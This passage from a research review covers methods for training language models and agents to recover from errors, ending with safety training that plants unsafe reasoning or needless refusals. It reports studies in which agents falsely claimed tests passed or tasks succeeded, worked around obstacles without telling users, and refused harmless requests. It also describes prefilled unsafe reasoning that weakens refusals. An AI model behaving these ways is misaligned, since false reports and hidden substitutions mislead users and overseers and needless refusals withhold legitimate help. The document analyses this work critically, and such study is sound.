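| New, harder questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 16.9 |
| Failure prefixes, aiming for 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 6.5 |
| Failure prefixes, all cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 3.3 |

Training on harder questions raised ordinary accuracy as much as training on failure prefixes did, but it left the model worse at recovering from mistakes than before training. Recovery is therefore a separate skill, which this model learned only by practising it. However, the models that practised recovery also benefited less from a correct prefix.

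These were the models' own natural errors, the kind that Wu and colleagues' models mostly failed to repair after imitation training. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't prove that the reward made the difference. The prefixes also differed from model to model, and nobody checked where in each answer the mistake occurred, so a model that makes its mistakes later would seem to recover better.

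Failure prefixes also go out of date. After 600 training steps the average stopped rising, and another 600 steps on the same prefixes didn't raise it above 44.5%. So the researchers went back to the step-600 model, collected new wrong answers from it on 2,124 questions, and trained it for 600 more steps. The average rose to 45.0%, or 44.8% when all the answers were cut halfway through. These gains are small, and all the figures are peaks on the same benchmarks the researchers used to judge progress, so they are weak evidence on their own. They agree, however, with SCoRe's result on fresh first attempts.

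### Whether accuracy rises because of recovery

The higher benchmark scores may come from recovering from mistakes, but a reasoning model that starts from the question alone may also have learned to make fewer of them.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, got gains from easy problems without having the model continue from a wrong solution and recover. They selected problems that a model had solved eight times out of eight, asked it to write two wrong solutions to each, and grouped these with six ordinary answers. The wrong solutions earn 0, so the group's rewards are no longer all the same, and GRPO makes such solutions less likely. Over eight benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.5%, compared with 28.9% for ordinary GRPO on the same problems. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.2%, compared with 38.7%.

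The content of the wrong solutions seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues added three zero rewards with no actual solutions behind them, the smaller model still improved to 30.7%, but the larger one fell to 35.9%, below ordinary GRPO. Nobody has compared Yang and colleagues' method with failure prefixes on the same model. Their results show that a useful contrast between right and wrong answers can raise first-try accuracy by itself, so Kim and colleagues' test with wrong prefixes is more direct evidence of recovery than their benchmark gains.

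### Practising correction and ordinary problem solving together

In *Learning from Failures*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) developed Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization (CIPO), which trains a model both to solve problems and to correct earlier solutions. In each training step, the model answers one batch of questions normally. In a second batch, each prompt also includes one of the model's recent solutions, with a note that its correctness is unknown, and the model has to write its own solution. The model earns a reward for correct answers in both batches.

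Unlike failure-prefix conditioning, CIPO also gives the model right solutions, in the second batch, and penalises it for turning them into wrong ones. Right solutions make up 30% of the batch at the start, and the program raises this share if the model begins to spoil them. A wrong answer normally gets a reward of 0, but it gets −1 if the solution in the prompt was right. CIPO also gives priority to questions that the model gets right three to six times out of eight, for the same reason that Kim and colleagues aim for half.

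Ren and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, for mathematics and Seed-Coder-8B, with 8 billion, for programming.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | CIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving mathematics problems | 46.8% | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| Correcting mathematics solutions | 67.6% | 70.7% | 75.4% |
| Solving programming problems | 46.6% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| Debugging programs | 60.8% | 62.5% | 65.0% |

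CIPO improved first-try accuracy and correction on both subjects. Its model writes about twice as many answers in each step as GRPO's, so to match this, the researchers also ran GRPO with twice as many questions or twice as many answers per question. The better of these runs reached 61.1% in mathematics, about three points below CIPO. PRIME, a rival method that rewards intermediate steps, reached 62.9%. The skill in correcting mathematics carried over to symbolic puzzles, where the correction score rose from 86.7% to 92.7%, but not to common-sense questions, where it fell from 49.1% to 48.7%.

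Without the penalty for spoiling right solutions, accuracy on mathematics problems fell to 57.4%, below that of ordinary GRPO, so practice in correction lowered accuracy overall. Ren and colleagues say the penalty prevents overcorrection. That is plausible, but the 57.4% measures how well the model solves problems from scratch, and they didn't report how often it spoiled a right solution.

Accuracy was 60.5% when the second batch used only solutions the model had written before training, instead of recent ones, and 60.2% when the share of correct solutions was fixed at half. Removing any one part of the method therefore took away most or all of its advantage over GRPO, which suggests that CIPO may need careful tuning on other models.

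### Starting just before the mistake

A developer can also start the model one step earlier, before it makes the mistake. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this in *MiRL* with an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B, which carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They ran it on 2,017 tasks while a stronger model flagged and replaced wrong steps, so that each run could continue and reveal later errors. Eight kinds of error accounted for 52% of the 12,746 wrong steps. The most common was making false claims about tests, such as saying they pass without running them.

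During training, the agent starts just before one of these wrong steps. It earns a reward only if it completes the task and another model judges that it has avoided the error in its next five steps. This trains avoidance rather than recovery, since the mistake is never in the context. These starting points are also harder to set up than a prefix in mathematics, because the agent's earlier commands have changed files on the computer. The researchers reran the commands in a fresh copy and discarded any case where the output differed, which left 219 of 640 starting points.

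On new starting points, the agent repeated the measured errors 43% to 57% less often on average, depending on the judge model. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% of samples. A similar agent trained on far more tasks, but only to complete them, still made such claims 22.5% of the time.

Starting the agent near its errors, instead of at the beginning of the same training tasks, raised its success on a 100-task benchmark by 7.9 points. But those training tasks were unusually hard for the agent, and the gain over ordinary training on randomly chosen tasks was only 1.9 points. The extra reward for avoiding the error added another 6.5 points. Tian and colleagues trained each version only once and chose its best checkpoint by its score on this same benchmark, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

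## Reinforcement learning from other models' mistakes and failing tools

A strong model can nearly always solve some problems, so collecting its wrong answers to them takes a lot of compute. Weaker models make mistakes more often, so some developers start a model from another model's flawed reasoning and reward it for finishing correctly. In the best study of this kind, accuracy rose by about two points, though it is unclear how much of the gain came from recovery. Developers of agents plant a different sort of mistake by making the agents' tools fail.

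### One planted error at the start of each solution

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the first steps of solutions, each with one subtle error. One step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees. The right formula is 180(n − 2)/n, so the step leads to 252° for a seven-sided polygon instead of about 129°.

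The researchers prefilled Qwen3-4B's turn with such steps and trained the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned −1. Some runs used only calculation errors, such as a dropped term, and some used only reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule. The main run used both. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems not used in training.

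| Training | Accuracy on clean problems | Accuracy after a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41% | 19% |
| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| With both kinds | 41% | 24% |

The main result is the 24% success rate in the last row, compared with 19% for ordinary training. But 100 problems are too few to establish a difference of this size. The standard error of a success rate p over n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.3 points for 24% and 3.9 points for 19%. The standard error of the difference is √(4.3² + 3.9²), or 5.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gain runs from about −6 to +16 points.

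This calculation treats the two results as independent, although both models answered the same problems, which usually makes a comparison more precise. But even in the most favourable case, where the model trained on flawed starts solved every problem the other model solved and five more, an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five points would require about 1,050 problems per model.

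Amjith and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "substantially" outperforms ordinary training, but they concede that the overlapping error bars prevent strong conclusions. The equal scores on clean problems are just as uncertain, since the data are compatible with a real loss of more than ten points. The scores for training on reasoning errors and on calculation errors differ by only two problems, which is no evidence for the researchers' plausible suggestion that reasoning errors teach a model to question logic instead of just redoing sums.

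The training was also very light, with 150 updates and only two answers per problem. If the model succeeds 20% of the time, both answers get the same reward in about two thirds of cases, and those pairs give GRPO no training signal. The experiment could easily have missed a larger effect that longer training would produce.

### How DenoiseRL controls the difficulty

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on a much larger scale, and adjusted the length of each flawed start as training went on. Their method works as follows:

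1. A weak model with 1.5 billion parameters answers each of 7,500 competition problems eight times. The researchers keep the problems for which it produced a wrong answer.
2. They cut a wrong solution to a prefix. A number ρ sets the fraction they keep, rounded to the nearest complete line. It starts at 0 and cannot exceed 0.5.
3. The stronger model continues from this prefix sixteen times. Each continuation earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
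4. GRPO updates the model on the continuations. A loss mask excludes the prefix, because the model didn't write it.
5. The program changes ρ for that problem and repeats the process.

The rule for changing ρ is

ρ ← ρ + α(a − target)

where a is the share of continuations that reached the right answer, α is 0.2 and the target is 0.75. Suppose ρ is 0.20 and fourteen of the sixteen continuations are right, so that a is 0.875. The new ρ is 0.20 + 0.2 × (0.875 − 0.75) = 0.225. If the wrong solution has 400 tokens, the model will next see about 90 of them instead of 80. If only eight continuations had been right, ρ would have dropped to 0.15 and the prefix to about 60 tokens.

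Once ρ settles for a problem, the program replaces that problem with a new one, which starts at the current average ρ. The rule also removes planted mistakes from the hardest problems. If the model solves a problem less than 75% of the time with no prefix, ρ falls to 0 and stays there, so the model practises that problem in the ordinary way.

A prefix from a wrong solution may contain no mistake. In one published example, the weak model correctly reduces a problem to the equation 4x³ − 11x + 4 = 0 and then tries possible roots one by one. The problem requires only sums of coordinates, and the stronger model switches to a formula that gives the sum of the roots directly. Xu, Xiao and colleagues count any prefix that lowers the model's success rate as noise, so their "recovery" includes abandoning a correct but unproductive approach.

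### What DenoiseRL achieved

The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in general reasoning. The models started these tests from the question alone.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with correct prefixes | GRPO with DenoiseRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 26.6% | 39.6% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 29.3% | 43.0% | 39.6% | 44.9% |

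DenoiseRL added 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one. With DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, it added 2.5 and 2.4 points. The gains were modest but appeared in all four comparisons.

Training on correct prefixes from the same weak model lowered accuracy by about three points compared with ordinary GRPO. Xu, Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit comes from recovering from errors, not from starting partway through a solution. But a correct prefix also makes a problem easier and gives the model less practice at beginning a solution. Differences in difficulty alone would probably have produced the same result.

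Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty matters a great deal. With ρ fixed at 0.2, the smaller model improved by 13.5 points over its untrained version, compared with 13.0 for ordinary GRPO. Adjusting one ρ for all problems together during training gave 13.9 points, and adjusting a separate ρ for each problem gave 15.6. So flawed starts of a fixed length added only half a point, and adjusting the length for each problem added about two more. Kim and colleagues had found that new, harder questions raised accuracy as much as failure prefixes did, and harder questions could work as well as flawed starts here too.

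The trained model also wrote longer responses, averaging 1,843 tokens during training compared with 974 for ordinary GRPO, and each training step took 1.37 times as long. Longer responses give a model room to check its work, which may be how it recovers from mistakes, but they also give it room to reason more carefully in the first place.

The largest gains were on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The weak model took the first actions, and a model with 7 billion parameters had to finish the task. In rooms like those used in training, it completed 96.3% of tasks, compared with 80.7% after ordinary GRPO. In unseen rooms, it completed 88.1%, compared with 79.9%. The gap in unseen rooms is about 11 of 134 tasks, a little under two standard errors.

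The result shows that the method works for both mathematical reasoning and household decisions. Xu, Xiao and colleagues describe this as transfer from the first to the second, but they trained the household model on household tasks, so the result doesn't show that a skill learned in one area carries over to the other.

### Which errors made the best practice

The researchers also compared three sources of flawed starts for the 4-billion-parameter model. Separately, they used fixed-length prefixes to measure how much each source lowered the model's success rate.

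| Source of the flawed start | Average accuracy after training | Average drop in success caused by the prefix | Same drop late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 42.2% | 6.9 points | 3.9 points |
| The model's own errors from before training | 40.7% | 14.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Random tokens | 40.5% | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |

The model's own errors misled it most at first, but soon stopped doing so. The weak model's errors were less misleading on average but remained difficult for longer. Random tokens barely disturbed the model, yet training with them still gave 0.9 points more than ordinary GRPO. About a third of DenoiseRL's gain on this model may therefore come from something other than learning to correct flawed reasoning.

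This comparison doesn't show that outside errors are better practice than a model's own errors. The model's own errors came from a frozen copy of it, and Kumar and colleagues had already found that old first attempts make poor practice for self-correction. A fair test would include fresh errors from the model as it improves. The weak model's errors were also better practice only in mathematics, where training on them gave an average of 50.1%, compared with 47.9% for the model's own errors. On the general reasoning benchmark, training on the model's own errors gave 12.2%, compared with 10.7% for the weak model's.

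### Why a reward might make outside errors more useful

Supervised training on planted errors taught small models to repair those errors but few of their own. If DenoiseRL did better with errors the model hadn't made itself, the reward is one possible reason. In the supervised examples, an admission of error always came right after the wrong line, and a program supplied the correction. A model could do well by learning to recognise the planted line. In DenoiseRL, nobody marks the mistake or supplies a correction. The model tries sixteen continuations, and training reinforces whatever worked.

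One published example concerns a school with between 150 and 200 students, whose number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. The weak model writes that 103 is between 150 and 200, and finds only two possible numbers, 193 and 199. Without pointing out any of these errors, the stronger model writes that it will re-evaluate the problem, works out the permitted range again and finds all nine numbers. The habit of starting again with a more reliable method could also help a model with its own mistakes, even when it can't locate them.

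Another possible reason is that DenoiseRL's errors stay hard to recover from, because it lengthens the flawed start whenever the model recovers too easily. Some of the supervised models repaired planted errors almost perfectly, after which they had little left to learn from those errors. DenoiseRL's errors also come from a language model's complete solutions, so they lack the recognizable patterns of errors that a program makes by changing digits.

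But the supervised study counted repairs of natural errors, whereas DenoiseRL's main results measure final accuracy from a clean start, which can rise even if the model gets no better at recovering from errors. The shrinking drop in the last column of the table above suggests that the model did learn to cope with flawed starts, but this was measured on training problems with the weak model's errors. Testing whether the skill transfers would require starting a DenoiseRL model from its own new mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did with their model. Without that test, there is no good evidence that rewards solve the transfer problem for outside errors.

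### What an agent should do when a tool fails

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a flight search or a file editor, reads the result and decides what to do next. A tool may time out or return false data, so the agent's context can contain errors the agent didn't make.

The right response depends on the fault. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) give three examples in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. If a server is temporarily unavailable, the agent should repeat the call. If an edit fails because a required field is empty, it should change the call. If the agent lacks permission to use a service, it should stop and tell the user. An agent that has only learned to persist will handle the first case well and the third badly.

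Current methods perform much worse when tools are faulty. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that noisy tools lower the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 81% to 61% on one set of customer service tasks. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten groups of tasks, and planted faults lowered the score in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 points.

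Part of the problem is the way agents receive error messages. When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's output, five of the six open models that Woo and colleagues tested retried the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers kept the failed call in the history and added a message in the user's turn that described the failure and gave a sentence of advice. On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another set of 24 tasks. Developers can thus get some of the benefit of recovery training without changing the model.

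### Training agents with faulty tools

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) used imitation to train an agent to recover from tool failures. They planted failures in records of successful work, cut each record at the failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery. This gave more than 50,000 training examples. When a tool fails in use, the trained agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows its listed recovery.

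With Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, PALADIN recovered from 89.7% of failures, compared with 32.8% for an agent trained only on successful work. Without the look-up it recovered from 61.4%, so training and look-up each account for about half of the gain. CRITIC, a rival agent that could consult recovery instructions 70% of the time in these tests, recovered from 76.3%, more than PALADIN did without the look-up. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the agent may partly have learned to recover in ways that GPT-5 grades highly. The published figures for Gemma's task success are inconsistent, at 78.4% in one place and 87.4% in another.

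*Fission-GRPO* combines the model's own errors with planted error messages. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a task, and a program checks its tool calls against the correct ones. If a call is wrong, another model writes a realistic error message that describes the fault without giving away the answer. The model then makes several new attempts with the failed call and the message in its context, and GRPO compares these attempts. Training uses the newest errors first, so that the model practices on errors like the ones it currently makes.

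This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a benchmark of multi-step tool use from 42.75% with ordinary GRPO to 46.75%. Zhang and colleagues found that success rose by 5.7 points on tasks in which the model made an error and by 1.75 points on the others, so most of the improvement came from recovery. When they replaced the tailored messages with a single generic one, accuracy was 44.0%, which suggests that specific feedback matters more than the extra attempts. Giving ordinary GRPO the same number of updates didn't close the gap.

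In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues instead made the environment unreliable at random. Their method, NoisyAgent, trains models with tools that fail or return truncated, misleading or padded results, and with simulated users who are vague or change their minds. At most half of the attempts at each task contain such noise. Once the model does almost as well with noise as without it, NoisyAgent adds more noise and makes it harder to handle.

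They also compare noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts with working tools, which all succeed, and four with broken tools, which all fail. If GRPO compares all eight together, the first four get an advantage of 1 and the others −1. Training then discourages whatever the model did when its tools broke, even if it was sensible. If GRPO compares the two groups separately, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't discourage what the model did. Dong and colleagues nevertheless compare clean and noisy attempts together in *Agent-Reflex*, with only a few noisy attempts in each group.

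Across six kinds of task, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with NoisyAgent averaged 25.9% when tested with noise, compared with 22.1% after the same reinforcement learning without noise. Training with noise did not reduce performance in tests without noise, where the model averaged 29.9%, compared with 28.6% after training without noise.

That depended on leaving some of the practice attempts without noise. The next table shows the results on food delivery tasks when Chen, Cai and colleagues changed the share of noisy attempts.

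| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noisy attempts | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Up to half noisy | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| All noisy | 13.25% | 14.75% |

With noise in every attempt, the model learned almost nothing and did even worse on noisy tests than the model trained without noise. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, similarly found that random tool failures during training can noticeably worsen a trip-planning agent's performance. This is probably because agents rarely succeed at long tasks, and random faults leave them even fewer successes to learn from.

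*Bench2Robust* avoids another problem with random faults: an agent may be rewarded for luck when it blindly repeats a call and the fault happens to clear. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues therefore decide in advance whether the agent can succeed by retrying, has to switch to another tool, or cannot complete the task. Each call to an unblocked tool also has up to a 40% chance of a fault. Six of the nine types of fault produce an error message, and the other three silently return partial, outdated or false data.

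Reinforcement learning in this environment raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate under faults from 20.1% to 26.4%, while its score without faults stayed at about 64%. The untrained model reached 36.9% when its prompt explained which errors usually clear up, which tools can replace one another and when to stop trying. Combining training with this prompt gave 40.8%. The prompt helped most with faults that produce an error message. When a tool returned false data, the prompt lowered success by 4.6 points, whereas training raised it by 10.5. This fits the idea that rules help an agent respond to faults it has detected, but that detecting a silent fault takes practice. However, the researchers trained each model only once.

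For *Agent-Reflex*, Dong and colleagues collected 24,510 error messages from real tools, sorted them into eight types and planted them in 557 simulated services. They fine-tuned a model on successful recoveries, then used reinforcement learning with occasional faults. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.1% on a benchmark of noisy tasks, compared with 25.9% for NoisyAgent.

Most of that lead seems to reflect the *Agent-Reflex* model's greater general ability. On the customer service half of the benchmark, its score fell from 62.1% without noise to 45.9% with it, while NoisyAgent's fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. On the other half, NoisyAgent had the higher score under noise.

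### Taking over failed or half-finished work

An agent may also have to recover from another agent's mistakes. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), a report by Letta, a company that develops agents, describes a test of this. GPT-4o-mini attempts a set of command-line tasks, and the developers keep the failed attempts. Another agent then takes over, with the altered files and a record of the earlier commands.

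The five models tested averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% when they took over failed work. Some of this drop may be because the second test used only tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed. But that could explain the whole drop only if GPT-4o-mini had solved at least 17% of the original tasks, which seems unlikely for such a weak model.

The models also ranked differently in recovery than on the original tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the original tasks with 34.8% but third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the original tasks but came first in recovery. *Recovery-Bench*, the NeurIPS paper on the same test, concludes that resistance to a polluted context is a distinct ability. These models are now old, so their scores matter less than the finding that ordinary benchmarks didn't predict recovery.

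Letta also varied what the second agent could see. Agents did worse than on the original tasks when they got only the altered files, worse still with a summary of the earlier commands, and worst with the full record. This may be because models tend to continue the patterns in their context. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment with very small models in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. But in their own tests, deleting the failed call made Llama models much worse at stopping when they should, so hiding the history is not a general solution.

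*ContinuityBench* interrupts agents partway through a task and has them resume with one of three amounts of information about what happened before, the lowest being none. It complements *Recovery-Bench* because inherited work can be unfinished without being wrong, and an agent that distrusts all of it would waste effort or undo good work.

### When a reward ignores what the agent reports

Most of these methods reward an agent for completing the task. Suppose an agent cannot open the file it needs, finds an older copy, uses that and reports success. If the final result passes the check, the agent earns the full reward whether or not it mentions the substitution. Training may then teach the agent to work around obstacles without telling the user, who might have objected.

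In *Bench2Robust*, an agent earns up to 1 for a completed task and up to 0.3 for an incomplete one, depending on how many required actions it took. On an impossible task, an agent that explains the obstacle earns no more than one that says nothing. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that their agents learned when to stop. They left out a reward for stopping because it might teach agents to give up too early, a form of overcorrection.

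Of these studies, only *PALADIN* reports how often agents falsely claimed success after a tool failure. The table shows its scores converted to the share of failures that led to such a claim.

| Model | Trained on successful work only | PALADIN without look-up | PALADIN with look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 32% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 32% | 31% | 5% |
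| AM-Thinking | 19% | 27% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35% | 43% | 19% |

Without the look-up, two of the four models made false claims about as often after recovery training as after training on successful work, and the other two made them more often. Three of the four nevertheless recovered from far more failures. These results show that an agent can get better at recovery without becoming more honest about failure, but Vuddanti and colleagues used imitation, so they didn't test the effect of rewards.

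The best evidence on rewards comes from *MiRL*, where an agent trained only to complete tasks made false claims about tests far more often than one also rewarded for avoiding such errors. Developers could use the same approach for tool faults by rewarding an agent for naming the obstacle as well as for getting past it. The environment in *Bench2Robust* already records which tasks are impossible, so it could reward an agent for honestly giving up on those tasks alone. An agent that can't tell whether a task is impossible would still have to weigh giving up too early against carrying on too long.

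## Planted unsafe reasoning and planted refusals in safety training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, but this training often makes them refuse some harmless ones too. Researchers at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM have tried to prevent both harmful help and needless refusals by planting bad reasoning that leads towards one or the other during training. Their results were strong, but other teams have only partly reproduced them.

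### Why a bad start leads to a bad answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, measured how much a model's answer depends on how its reasoning begins. They had a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters reason about 313 harmful requests. They then prefilled stronger models with the first 200 words of that reasoning and let them continue. GPT-4o judged whether each final response was safe.

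A model with 32 billion parameters responded safely to 72% of the requests when it did all the reasoning itself, but to only 35% when it continued from the weak model's reasoning. Good reasoning had an equally large effect. The weak model responded safely to 14% of the requests on its own and to 51% when it continued from the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The effect also appears in competition mathematics, where the larger model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued from the weak model's openings.

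The likely cause is too little practice at recovering from mistakes, the same problem that made imitation-trained cars drift off the road. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model practises only on responses it began itself, so once it usually starts safely, it rarely has an unsafe start to recover from.

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had described a similar weakness in models that don't write out their reasoning. Safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a response, so it did little once a response had started badly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary helpful examples and "safety recovery examples", which are responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Afterwards, safety training had more influence on the later tokens of harmful responses.

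*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a follow-up method in which the model learns to write a special token that discards its response so far and starts again. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models often have the information they need to stop. When researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, they could read a clear signal of harmfulness from the model's internal states, even deep into a harmful response. Noticing the problem was therefore not the main difficulty, which Ye and colleagues had also found with arithmetic problems.

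Safety recovery examples always end in a refusal, so they give a model no practice in abandoning a refusal that was unnecessary.

### How RECAP plants errors in both directions

RECAP, which Peng and colleagues first posted in October 2025, gives models practice in both. It works as follows:

1. For each harmful request, a model with 7 billion parameters and little safety training writes five pieces of reasoning. The researchers keep one that an automated filter classes as unsafe, or the least safe one if none qualifies, and cut it to 500 words.
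2. They fine-tune a copy of the same model on safety examples alone, which makes it refuse far too much. This copy writes the openings for harmless requests.
3. They prefill these openings for half of the safety prompts. The other half have no planted reasoning.
4. The model in training writes sixteen continuations of each prompt. Automated judges score only the final response, for safety if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was harmless.
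5. DAPO, the refinement of GRPO, updates the model on the tokens it wrote itself. It skips prompts on which every response was bad or every response was good.

In one example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The planted reasoning starts with a claim that the question is unsafe. A model with ordinary training then refused, while the RECAP model went on to explain proper ways to stop a program. In another example, the planted reasoning contains the start of a plan for building a network of hijacked computers. The RECAP model continued with "But wait, why would someone want to do this?" and declined.

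A model that always refuses gets no reward on the harmless requests, and one that always complies gets little on the harmful ones. Following the planted reasoning fails on both. But because every planted opening is wrong, a model could succeed on these prompts by doing the opposite of what the opening suggests, without judging the request. It still has to learn to judge requests for the prompts with no planted opening. However, the training never rewards it for continuing from supplied reasoning that is correct.

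### What RECAP achieved

Peng and colleagues trained two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones of a kind that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without planted errors. The comparison models had the same training without planted reasoning. Scores in the table are percentages averaged over three runs, and higher is better.

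| Test | 8 billion: before training | Ordinary training | RECAP | 14 billion: before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on direct harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Safe on the same requests after an unsafe start | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Safe on disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
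| Helpful on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Helpful on harmless requests (Fortress) | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Correct on competition mathematics (MATH500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The gain is largest after an unsafe start, as expected, because that test closely resembles the training. The gain on disguised requests is more impressive because those tests had no planted reasoning. RECAP also protected better than ordinary training against several kinds of attack that were not included in training.

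The benefit for harmless requests is less consistent. Ordinary training made the 8-billion-parameter model much less helpful on XSTest, and RECAP reversed the loss. The larger model had no such loss, and RECAP did not raise its score. The smaller model's low score of 78.0% after ordinary training also seems to depend on the details of the training. With ordinary training, it scored 90.4% when Peng and colleagues left out the mathematics problems and 89.2% when they replaced the graded safety reward with a yes-or-no one.

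The safest conclusion is that planted reasoning did not harm math performance. Over three runs, the smaller model averaged 84.3% on MATH500 with RECAP and 83.1% without it, each with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Peng and colleagues don't claim that RECAP caused the difference.

RECAP models also reflected on their own reasoning more often. On WildJailbreak, without planted openings, they did so in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for models given ordinary training. When the reasoning began with planted unsafe text, only 31% of the first reflections came in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, so the model was not just reacting to the point where the planted text ended.

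### How much to plant

Peng and colleagues varied the design on the smaller model, using the 2,000 safety prompts and planting errors only for the harmful requests. The next table shows the results for different shares of harmful requests with planted reasoning.

| Share planted | Safe after an unsafe start | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress | Helpful on XSTest | Helpful on Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
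| 0% | 87.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| 25% | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 | 88.8 |

Safety on disguised requests rose as the share of harmful requests with planted reasoning increased to three quarters, then fell. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model always given an unsafe opening never learns to begin safe reasoning on its own. The first column of scores supports this, because recovery from unsafe starts kept improving up to 100%, even as safety fell on the disguised requests, which had no planted opening.

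Helpfulness fell steadily once the share rose above 25%. XSTest has only 250 harmless questions, so a score near 92% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be chance. But scores on both tests fell by about six points as the share rose from 25% to 100%, which is unlikely to be chance. Peng and colleagues chose 50% as a compromise.

The length of the planted reasoning also mattered. Going from 100 to 500 words raised safety on WildJailbreak from 73.9% to 83.7%, while helpfulness on XSTest slipped only from 92.4% to 91.2%. At 700 words, the scores dropped to 80.6% and 86.8%. The paper attributes this to the model relying too heavily on the text it was given. But safety on Fortress kept rising, from 83.0% to 86.5%, so there is stronger evidence that very long planted reasoning reduces helpfulness than that it reduces safety.

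Training with safe openings worked much worse than training with none. A model trained with them responded safely to 71.9% of direct harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for one trained without planted reasoning and 98.1% for one trained with unsafe openings. On WildJailbreak, the scores were 33.9%, 63.4% and 89.5%, in the same order. The model could earn the reward by continuing a safe opening, so it learned little about recognising harm. DenoiseRL's correct prefixes had a similar but smaller effect in mathematics.

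### Unnecessary refusal as overcorrection

In safety training, overcorrection means refusing harmless requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested refused too much after safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmless wording in harmful training examples, which the model learns to refuse along with the harmful part. In the model's internal states, the harmless requests it rejects are closer to such wording than the harmless requests it accepts are.

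In the terms of signal detection theory, a refusal of a harmful request is a hit and a refusal of a harmless one is a false alarm. Fortress contains both kinds of request, so its scores give a rough estimate of sensitivity and threshold. (It is rough because Fortress grades safety with a detailed rubric instead of counting refusals.)

| Training | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
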